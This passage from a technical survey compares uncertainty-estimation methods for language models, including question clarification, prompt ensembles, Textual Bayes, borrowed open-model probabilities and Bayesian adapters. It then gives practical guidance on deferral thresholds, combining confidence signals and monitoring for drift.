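Hou and colleagues instead try to remove the ambiguity. They ask a language model for several clarified versions of a question, put each version to the main model ten times, and group the answers by meaning. The calculation is the same as for posterior disagreement, with clarified questions in place of posterior samples. Here, disagreement between the answers to different versions indicates an ambiguous question, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The average entropy of the answers within each version is the remaining uncertainty.

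Suppose the question is "Who is the mayor?" and the clarified versions specify Kežmarok and Levoča. If the model always gives one name for Kežmarok and a different name for Levoča, the ambiguity accounts for 1 bit of uncertainty, and none remains after clarification. If it splits evenly between two names for each town, with four different names in all, the total uncertainty is 2 bits and clarification removes only 1 bit.

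The ambiguity score identified ambiguous questions fairly well. On AmbigQA, a set of search questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear, its AUROC was 0.72 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications. Semantic entropy and asking the model directly whether the question was ambiguous both reached only 0.55. When people wrote the clarifications, the score's AUROC rose to 0.90, so much of the remaining error came from poor clarifications.

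The evidence for the remaining part is much weaker. To detect errors, Hou and colleagues had a model rephrase each question and used the total entropy, which reached an AUROC of 0.72 on the search questions and 0.90 on mathematics. They did not test whether the remaining part alone finds errors. They also note that the remaining part estimates epistemic uncertainty only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. The prime-number question breaks this assumption. It has nothing to clarify, so all 2 bits remain and would count as missing knowledge.

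### Putting an earlier answer in the prompt

In 2024, Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed a test that can handle questions with several right answers. It checks whether showing the model one of its own answers changes its next answer. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts the method to programming. The method collects several answers, adds each one to the original prompt and queries the model again, groups the answers, and computes the mutual information between the earlier answer and the next one.

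Suppose a model names the Poprad and the Hornád equally often when asked which river Kežmarok is on, but if the prompt mentions either one as a possible answer, the model repeats it 90% of the time. The mutual information is then 0.53 bits. If the model answers "Name a river in Slovakia" with an even split between the same two rivers, whichever one the prompt mentions, the mutual information is zero.

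The argument for treating this as epistemic uncertainty starts from what a perfectly informed source would do. Its second answer would not depend on its first, because it would have nothing to learn from it. Its joint distribution over two answers is therefore a product, *P*(*y*₁)*P*(*y*₂). If *Q* is the model's joint distribution, with *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ for the two answers taken separately, the distance from the truth splits exactly:

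$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P \times P) = I_Q(y_1; y_2) + \mathrm{KL}(Q_1\,\|\,P) + \mathrm{KL}(Q_2\,\|\,P)$$

The last two terms can't be negative, so the mutual information *I*<sub>*Q*</sub> is a lower bound on how far the model is from the truth. A high value means that the model's distribution must be wrong somewhere, but the model can also be wrong when the value is low. If it always names the Hornád, the earlier answer never varies, so the mutual information is zero whether or not that answer is correct.

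More generally, the mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the model's first answer. The method can therefore help determine whether variation among repeated samples comes from missing knowledge, but it can't detect missing knowledge when the samples don't vary. It should help most on a mixture of questions, some with one right answer and some with many.

The argument also depends on the wording of the prompt. If the prompt mentions 7 as a prime below ten, a model may avoid repeating it and choose among 2, 3 and 5. If it did this whichever prime the prompt mentioned, the mutual information would be 0.42 bits, even though the model knows all four.

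The programming version calculates the mutual information from the probabilities of the replies, so it needs an interface that returns those probabilities. Someone who can see only the text could estimate the mutual information by counting replies, but this takes more calls and gives noisier results.

### Varying the instructions

Since users can't change a closed model's weights, some methods treat the prompt as the uncertain quantity. In an early test, Hou and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 five different sets of worked examples and treated the results as the predictions of five models. The supposedly aleatoric part of the uncertainty averaged 0.13 for both clear and ambiguous questions, although it should be higher for ambiguous ones. Changing the prompt did not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty as posterior samples are meant to, which is a reason for caution about these methods.

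Tonolini, Aletras and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, write several instructions with the same meaning and average the model's predictions over them:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k\, p(y \mid x, \text{prompt}_k)$$

They learn the weights *w*<sub>*k*</sub> from a small labelled set by variational inference. They describe the result as approximately a Bayesian input layer that gives a lower bound on the model's expected error. This makes sense because every layer after the input stays fixed. They report better calibration than several baselines on text classification.

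This benefit doesn't always carry over to other tasks. *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025) found that standard prompt ensembles did not generalise well when models judged which of two generated images was better. Letting the prompts' weights depend on the kind of image improved both accuracy and calibration.

*Textual Bayes* (Ross, Vouitsis and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts instead of using a fixed list. It applies Bayes' rule to the prompt *θ* instead of the weights. The prior *p(θ)* is the probability that a language model writes *θ* when given a person's description of what the prompt should contain. The likelihood is the probability that the model gives the correct answers to labelled questions when prompted with *θ*.

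To draw prompts from this posterior, they start with "Answer the question. Think step-by-step." and have a language model propose a revision *θ′*. With *g(θ)* for the prior times the likelihood, and *q(θ′ | θ)* for the probability of proposing *θ′* from *θ*, they accept the revision with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{g(\theta')\,q(\theta \mid \theta')}{g(\theta)\,q(\theta' \mid \theta)}\right)$$

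This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It always accepts a revision when the ratio is at least 1 and sometimes accepts a worse one, so it keeps moving among good prompts instead of stopping at the best one. After 20 to 60 steps, Ross and colleagues keep ten prompts and get one answer from each. Confidence is the share of the ten answers that agree.

They tested GPT-4o on 30 competition mathematics problems (AIME) and 100 questions from SimpleQA, and GPT-4o mini on 100 questions about research papers (QASPER). Every method in the table used ten answers per question.

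| Prompts | AIME, accuracy | AIME, ECE | SimpleQA, accuracy | SimpleQA, ECE | QASPER, accuracy | QASPER, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | 9.0% | 0.315 | 47.8% | 0.180 | 56.5% | 0.262 |
| One optimised prompt | 11.9% | 0.274 | 46.6% | 0.177 | 58.8% | 0.216 |
| Stock openings, such as "You are a kind AI agent." | 7.2% | 0.197 | 47.3% | 0.184 | 59.7% | 0.239 |
| Ten prompts from the posterior | 15.0% | 0.220 | 48.6% | 0.154 | 60.9% | 0.177 |

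Part of the improvement in ECE comes from higher accuracy. If the models were overconfident at every level, average confidence on QASPER fell from about 83% to 79% while accuracy rose by 4 points, so each change accounts for about half of the gain. Ross and colleagues do not report how well agreement ranked right answers above wrong ones, but they did test whether it identified QASPER questions that the model could not answer because the relevant passage was missing. The AUROC for this was 0.78 with the sampled prompts and 0.76 with the fixed one.

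Another experiment, on short biographies, gives better evidence that the variation between prompts is itself informative. Ross and colleagues generated alternative biographies with five sampled prompts at zero temperature, so nearly all the variation came from the prompts. They then removed claims that appeared in few of the alternatives. For the same factual accuracy, this method removed fewer claims than when the alternatives were five random replies to one prompt.

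The prompts are only rough samples from the posterior. Each step estimates the likelihood from a single labelled question and raises it to a power chosen for performance, and this power changes how widely the prompts vary. When a vendor withholds token probabilities, the method takes them from an open model instead. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 for this, so the prompts were selected partly for how well they worked with Llama.

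Whether uncertainty about prompts counts as epistemic depends on the definition. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that it does, because a developer can reduce it by choosing a clearer prompt. But knowing the best prompt would not supply a fact the model never learned. The ICLR version of *Textual Bayes* replaces "Quantifying Uncertainty" in its subtitle with the more precise "Quantifying Prompt Uncertainty".

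### Borrowing another model's probabilities

All the methods so far keep the closed model's weights fixed. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, add a second model with different weights. They take the answer from a closed model, put the same multiple-choice question to an open model, and use the open model's probability for its own answer as the confidence score.

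They tested this on 12 sets of questions with Llama 2 70B as the open model. For GPT-3.5, AUROC rose from 0.51 with stated confidence to 0.71 with Llama's probabilities. For GPT-4, it rose only from 0.65 to 0.66, but combining the two signals, with a 40% weight on Llama's probability, raised it to 0.70.

Much of that gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 on half of the questions and used only eight different values in total. Giving Llama's probability a weight of 0.1%, enough to order answers with the same stated confidence, raised AUROC to 0.69. Combining stated confidences from five GPT-4 replies did slightly better, at 0.72, and adding Llama's probabilities raised this to 0.74.

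Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that an open model can identify hard questions even when it can't answer them. The score seems to work better when the two models get the same questions right. The correlation with GPT-4's right answers was 0.39 for Llama 2 70B and 0.19 for the weaker 13B version.

However, the score does not depend on the closed model's answer. If GPT-4 names the Hornád and Llama gives 95% to the Poprad, GPT-4's answer still gets a confidence of 95%. A natural fix is to use the open model's probability for the closed model's answer, which here would be at most 5%. This would also be closer to posterior disagreement, because it compares the predictions of two separately trained models. But a weaker model is not a sample from a stronger model's posterior, and it may disagree only because it is less accurate. Both models may also have learned the same mistake from similar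 training data.

### Access and number of calls

The table assumes ten replies wherever a method relies on repeated sampling, and leaves out the calls needed to group answers by meaning.

| Method | What changes | Access needed | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement or semantic entropy | Only the random draw | Text | 10 |
| Input clarification with five versions | The meaning of the question | Text | 51 |
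| Earlier answer in the prompt | The answer shown to the model | Token probabilities, or text with more calls | 10, plus 10 for each distinct answer if counting replies |
| Bayesian prompt ensembles | The wording of the instructions | Answer probabilities and a small labelled set | 1 for each prompt |
| Textual Bayes | The instructions | Text, labelled questions and an open model | 10 |
| Open model's probabilities | The model | Text, plus an open model | 1, plus 1 run of the open model |

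Textual Bayes also requires a search for prompts before the first question, which Ross and colleagues describe as expensive. An application that asks thousands of similar questions can reuse the prompts for all of them, but the search would be hard to justify for a few unrelated questions.

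## Comparing the two signals and choosing between them

Anyone who can run a model's weights can also ask the model how confident it is, so one experiment could show which signal is better at finding errors. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have tested both a weight posterior fitted to training data and a confidence stated in text on the same model's answers. Researchers have mostly studied one signal or the other. For example, the benchmark of Bayesian adapters by Samplawski and colleagues has no stated-confidence baseline, and the 80-model comparison by Tao and colleagues doesn't include a weight posterior.

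### The nearest comparisons

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, come closest to comparing the two signals. They had five open models solve three sets of arithmetic word problems with dropout turned off. They then ran each model over its own fixed replies several times with dropout on, and measured the disagreement between runs as the mutual information at the tokens of the final answer. A fixed formula converted this into a confidence score, with lower disagreement giving higher confidence. They compared this score with P(True), which comes from the model's judgement of its own answer.

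The dropout score had the lower ECE in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Its advantage was largest on GSMHard, the most difficult dataset, where its ECE averaged 0.11, compared with 0.34 for P(True).

This is weak evidence for posteriors. Ma and colleagues searched for the best dropout rate for each model and dataset but did not tune P(True). More dropout increases disagreement and lowers confidence, so choosing the rate separately for each dataset can effectively recalibrate the dropout score. When they corrected P(True) with isotonic regression, its ECE fell below that of the dropout score in 14 of the 15 cases. That comparison favors P(True), because the dropout score was not corrected in the same way. P(True) is also a token probability, not a number the model writes.

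Averaging the token probabilities over the whole reply, with either an arithmetic or a geometric mean, gave the lowest ECE in eight of the 15 cases. This simpler score needs no extra runs of the model, whereas the dropout score needed about five.

Zhang and colleagues included P(True) among the baselines for TokUR. On the MATH500 problems with Llama 3.1 8B, TokUR's epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.83 and P(True) had 0.33. That is far below chance, and reversing the P(True) score would give 0.67, so it may reflect the prompt more than the model's knowledge. The comparison also doesn't test a weight posterior, because TokUR's noise isn't fitted to any data.

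### Why results from separate papers don't settle it

The best figures for the two signals are not directly comparable, because the difference between them could reflect the model, the task or the training. Laplace-LoRA reached an ECE of 0.021 on Winogrande-small with Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on 640 questions with two options each. DeepSeek-R1's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.055 on MMLU-Pro. That model is far larger, reasoned before answering the exam questions, and had no fine-tuning for them.

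The choice of metrics also makes the two signals harder to compare. Papers on adapter posteriors usually report NLL and rarely AUROC, while papers on stated confidence do the opposite. ECE is the main measure they share, and it doesn't show how well either signal ranks answers.

A comparison of the two signals can depend on how the experimenter reads the token probability, even when the model and answers stay the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared stated confidence with token probability for five open models on four sets of questions. They fixed each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probability. In one context that text was the bare question, and in another it was the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability.

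Switching from the bare question to the original prompt changed the ECE gap between the two signals by 0.287 on average, compared with an average gap of 0.304 with the bare question. The better signal changed in 8 of the 20 model-dataset combinations, counting only changes that the confidence intervals supported. The AUROC gap changed by 0.189, more than its starting size of 0.145, and the better signal again changed in 8 combinations.

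Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70 throughout. Token probability looked clearly worse after the bare question, at 0.57, and better after the original prompt, at 0.76. A likely reason is that a chat model given only a question tends to reply in a full sentence, so a two-word answer gets a low probability whether or not it is right. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess removed most of the difference. With that prompt as the starting point, the ECE gap moved by 0.113, and the intervals did not support any change in which signal did better.

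Grading answers by exact match with the reference answer also changed the ECE gap, by 0.181 when the token probability came from the bare question but by only 0.005 when it came from the original prompt. With multiple-choice questions, the signal with the higher AUROC never changed.

Kim and Kang tested token probabilities from a single model, not a posterior. Their result is still a reason for caution when comparing a posterior with stated confidence, because every posterior sample also assigns token probabilities under some prompt, and averaging the samples doesn't remove the effect of a prompt they all share.

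### A fair test

A fair comparison would start by fine-tuning one ordinary adapter, collecting its answers to new questions and grading each answer once. It would then test both scores on those graded answers. This works best with a method that leaves the trained adapter unchanged. Laplace-LoRA does so, as Yang and colleagues note, but BLoB trains a different adapter, which may give different answers.

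The posterior should provide two scores, the average probability of the fixed answer and the disagreement between samples. The experimenter should compute both with the prompt that produced the answer, then ask the model, with the same adapter on, to state its confidence in a follow-up message. Fine-tuning on bare answer letters may damage this ability, so it would be worth asking the original model too, with the adapter off. That would be a separate score, since the original model might not have given the same answer. Kim and Kang found that models' confidence in a correct supplied answer was, on average, only 0.056 higher than their confidence in another model's wrong answer to the same question.

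Each score should be calibrated on the same graded answers. Otherwise, a calibrated posterior score might beat an uncalibrated self-reported percentage only because of the calibration. The test also needs three baselines: the ordinary adapter with temperature scaling, agreement among as many replies as there are posterior samples, and the same confidence for every answer.

A second version of the test would give both methods the same total number of labels. With 640 labels, one team could train on all of them and fit a posterior, while another trained on 512 and used the other 128 to correct the model's stated confidence. This would test the main practical argument for posteriors, that they don't require held-out labels.

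The results should include AUROC and the Brier score as well as ECE, with confidence intervals for the differences between the two signals' scores on the same questions. If 700 of 1,000 answers are right, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.03, so a test with a few hundred questions could easily miss a useful difference. Several training runs with different random seeds would show how much the results depend on the seed.

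A comparison of the two signals should also include the computation they require. In the Bayesian-LoRA experiments, Lin and colleagues report that training took 1.23 times as long as with an ordinary adapter and used almost the same peak memory. Prediction took about 1.5 times as long with two samples and 2.8 times as long with four. For stated confidence, the added computation comes mainly from the extra request and any reasoning the model writes before its number.

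Testing whether disagreement measures missing knowledge would require a separate experiment. The experimenter could add training data and check whether the model's answers improve more on the questions with the most disagreement than on other questions with the same predictive entropy.

### Choosing by situation

With a closed model, the practical options are to ask the model how confident it is or to ask it the same question several times. Doing both is usually best if the budget allows. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking for a confidence repeatedly gave a more stable signal than asking once, and that hedging words were hard to turn into reliable numbers. An open model's probabilities can serve as a further signal, but they describe the open model's knowledge rather than the closed model's.

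Relying on a single stated confidence remains risky with recent models. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna was asked to pick the legal holding of a case from a list, or decline if none fitted. It picked one for 60% of the questions that had no correct option, and its confidence in those picks averaged 91%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29 over the 1,000 questions, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two models built for such decisions. Declining whenever its confidence was below 90% removed many of the wrong picks, but finding that threshold required labelled data.

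For an open model fine-tuned on a few hundred examples, a sensible first step is to train for fewer passes through the data, hold back some labels and fit a temperature. Ma and colleagues found that 50 graded answers reduced calibration error substantially, although the number needed depends on how often the model is wrong. Llama 3.1 8B got 35% of GSMHard problems and 82% of GSM8K problems right, so a random 50 of its answers would include about 32 errors on GSMHard and about nine on GSM8K. If there are no labels to spare for fitting a temperature, BLoB or Laplace-LoRA is a reasonable choice, but even then a small graded sample is needed to catch a posterior that is much too wide.

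The case for a posterior is weaker when labels are plentiful, because the Bayesian methods and the ordinary adapter perform similarly on large training sets and temperature scaling takes almost no compute. A more complex method may not help with deferral either. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested ways of choosing which of a small model's answers to pass to a larger one, Gemma 4 31B. A rule learned from labelled examples did no better than passing on the answers with the lowest top probability. The interval for the difference in accuracy ran from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 0.4.

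The best reason to build a posterior is to choose which data to label. Disagreement among models sampled from the posterior is meant to be low on questions that no label would settle, while stated confidence can be low whether or not a label would help. ScalaBL is a sensible method to try first, given its result in the benchmark's simulation, with randomly chosen examples as a baseline.

For free-form answers, sampling agreement is the easiest signal to start with, and it was the best one in the tests by Müller and colleagues. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) offers an alternative for people who can train several adapters. Its method groups answers by meaning and records the lowest and highest probability that any of five adapters gives to each meaning. The system answers only if one meaning's lowest probability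 is above every other meaning's highest.

Suppose the adapters give the Poprad a probability between 60% and 85%, and the Hornád between 10% and 30%. The system answers "the Poprad", because its lowest probability (60%) is above the Hornád's highest (30%). If another adapter gives the Poprad 35% and the Hornád 60%, the ranges overlap and the system returns both names.

When all methods answered the same share of questions, this rule was more accurate than semantic entropy and Laplace-LoRA by up to 19 percentage points on CoQA, which contains conversations about a passage, and by up to 9.5 points on TriviaQA with supporting text. The adapters deliberately differed in rank, learning rate and training examples, so they are not strictly posterior samples. Adding adapters can only widen the ranges, which makes the system answer less often. The system will still give a wrong answer if all five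 adapters assign high confidence to it.

### When to answer alone

A threshold for sending answers to a person should come from the costs involved. Suppose an error costs 10, a human check costs 1, and the person always finds the right answer. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, leaving it unchecked costs 10(1 − *p*) on average. The system should answer alone only when this is less than 1, which means when *p* is above 90%. In general,

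$$p > 1 - \frac{\text{cost of a check}}{\text{cost of an error}}$$

Here *p* has to be the real chance of being right. If answers stated at 95% are right only 80% of the time, the average loss is 2 per unchecked answer, so a person should have checked them all. Confident errors are common. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites audits of medical models on brain MRI in which the average stated confidence on wrong answers was between 82% and 97%.

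The following table gives an invented example with 1,000 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right | Average cost if unchecked | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 96% | 0.4 | Answer alone |
| 95% | 500 | 80% | 2 | Check |
| 80% | 200 | 60% | 4 | Check |

If the system took the stated confidence at face value, it would check only the bottom group, for a total cost of 1,320. That is more than the 1,000 it would cost to ignore the stated confidence and check every answer. If the system used each group's measured accuracy instead, it would leave only the 99% group unchecked, and the total cost would fall to 820.

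The same calculation works for a posterior's average probability, but for disagreement only after a mapping fitted on graded answers.

Some teams have a fixed number of checks rather than a cost per check. If reviewers can read 100 of every 1,000 answers, they should read the 100 with the lowest scores, so only the ranking of the scores matters.

Human reviewers also miss errors. If they miss a fifth of them, checking an answer that is 80% likely to be right costs 1.4 on average instead of 1, and the threshold falls from 90% to 87.5%. Telling reviewers that a model declined to answer may also do harm. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians working without a model.

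### Combining signals

A user with several scores for each answer can fit one formula to all of them. Logistic regression extends Platt scaling in this way. Writing *c* for stated confidence, *s* for sampling agreement and *I* for posterior disagreement,

$$\hat c = \sigma\bigl(a\,\operatorname{logit}(c) + b\,s - d\,I + e\bigr)$$

We fit *a*, *b*, *d* and *e* to graded answers. A user of a closed model would leave out *I*. Suppose the fit gives *a* = 0.5, *b* = 3 and *e* = −2.5. If the model states 95% confidence in an answer, the formula then gives 88% if all ten replies agree and 62% if only half do. Unlike rescaling one score, combining the signals can change how the answers rank and so improve AUROC.

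The gain from combining signals depends on how much each adds to the others. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports one set of averages over several models, with an AUROC of 0.775 for stated confidence at the largest number of samples, 0.707 for agreement and 0.824 for the two together. These models write out their reasoning, and the confidence they state afterward may contain information that agreement lacks.

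Stated confidence added much less in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026). The paper compared three signals of whether Gemma 3 27B had correctly answered SimpleQA's short factual questions. Of what the signals together explained about correctness, 72% came from a calibrated token probability alone, 4% from a stated confidence category alone, and 3% from a stated number alone. The rest was information they shared. But the three together explained very little, so none would have been a good filter.

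Someone with access to the weights can vary the model while also randomly sampling its replies. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) reports that adding random noise inside the model while it generated ten replies to each question raised the AUROC of answer entropy from 0.716 to 0.761, without lowering accuracy.

The signals can also come from different models. *ConfTriage* (2026) describes a system for judging whether lung nodules are malignant. A language model decides the cases it is confident about, which were 76.5% of the total, and passes the rest to a specialised network that uses Monte Carlo dropout. However, *OmniMed-Jev* also cites work in which passing on uncertain cases brought no savings on medical questions.

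### Watching for drift

A threshold that worked at launch can fail when the questions, prompt or model change. Ma and colleagues found that corrections to confidence scores can also transfer badly. Llama 3.1 8B's average answer-token probability had an ECE of 0.166 on GSM8K. Isotonic regression fitted to the same model's answers on the harder GSMHard problems raised the ECE to 0.355, presumably because it was fitted to data with many more errors. A correction fitted to Qwen3-4B's answers on GSM8K raised it to 0.624.

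Scores can reveal some changes without labels. If the share of answers above the threshold rises from 60% to 80% in a week, something has changed, though the model may just be getting easier questions. With a posterior, rising disagreement among samples can suggest that questions have moved away from the fine-tuning data. But steady scores don't prove that accuracy has held up.

People therefore need to keep grading a random sample of answers, including those the system accepted without a check. If they grade only the answers sent for review, they will miss the confident errors. Suppose the accuracy of accepted answers falls from 95% to 90%. In a sample of 200 accepted answers, the expected number of errors rises from 10 to 20, and 20 or more errors would be rare if accuracy had not changed. In a sample of 40, the expected number rises from two to four, and four or more errors would occur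 about one time in seven even if accuracy had not changed.

Retraining an adapter calls for a new graded sample, as does a vendor's update to a closed model. For agents, the sample should be large enough to examine early and late steps separately, because Lin and colleagues found overconfidence in late steps.
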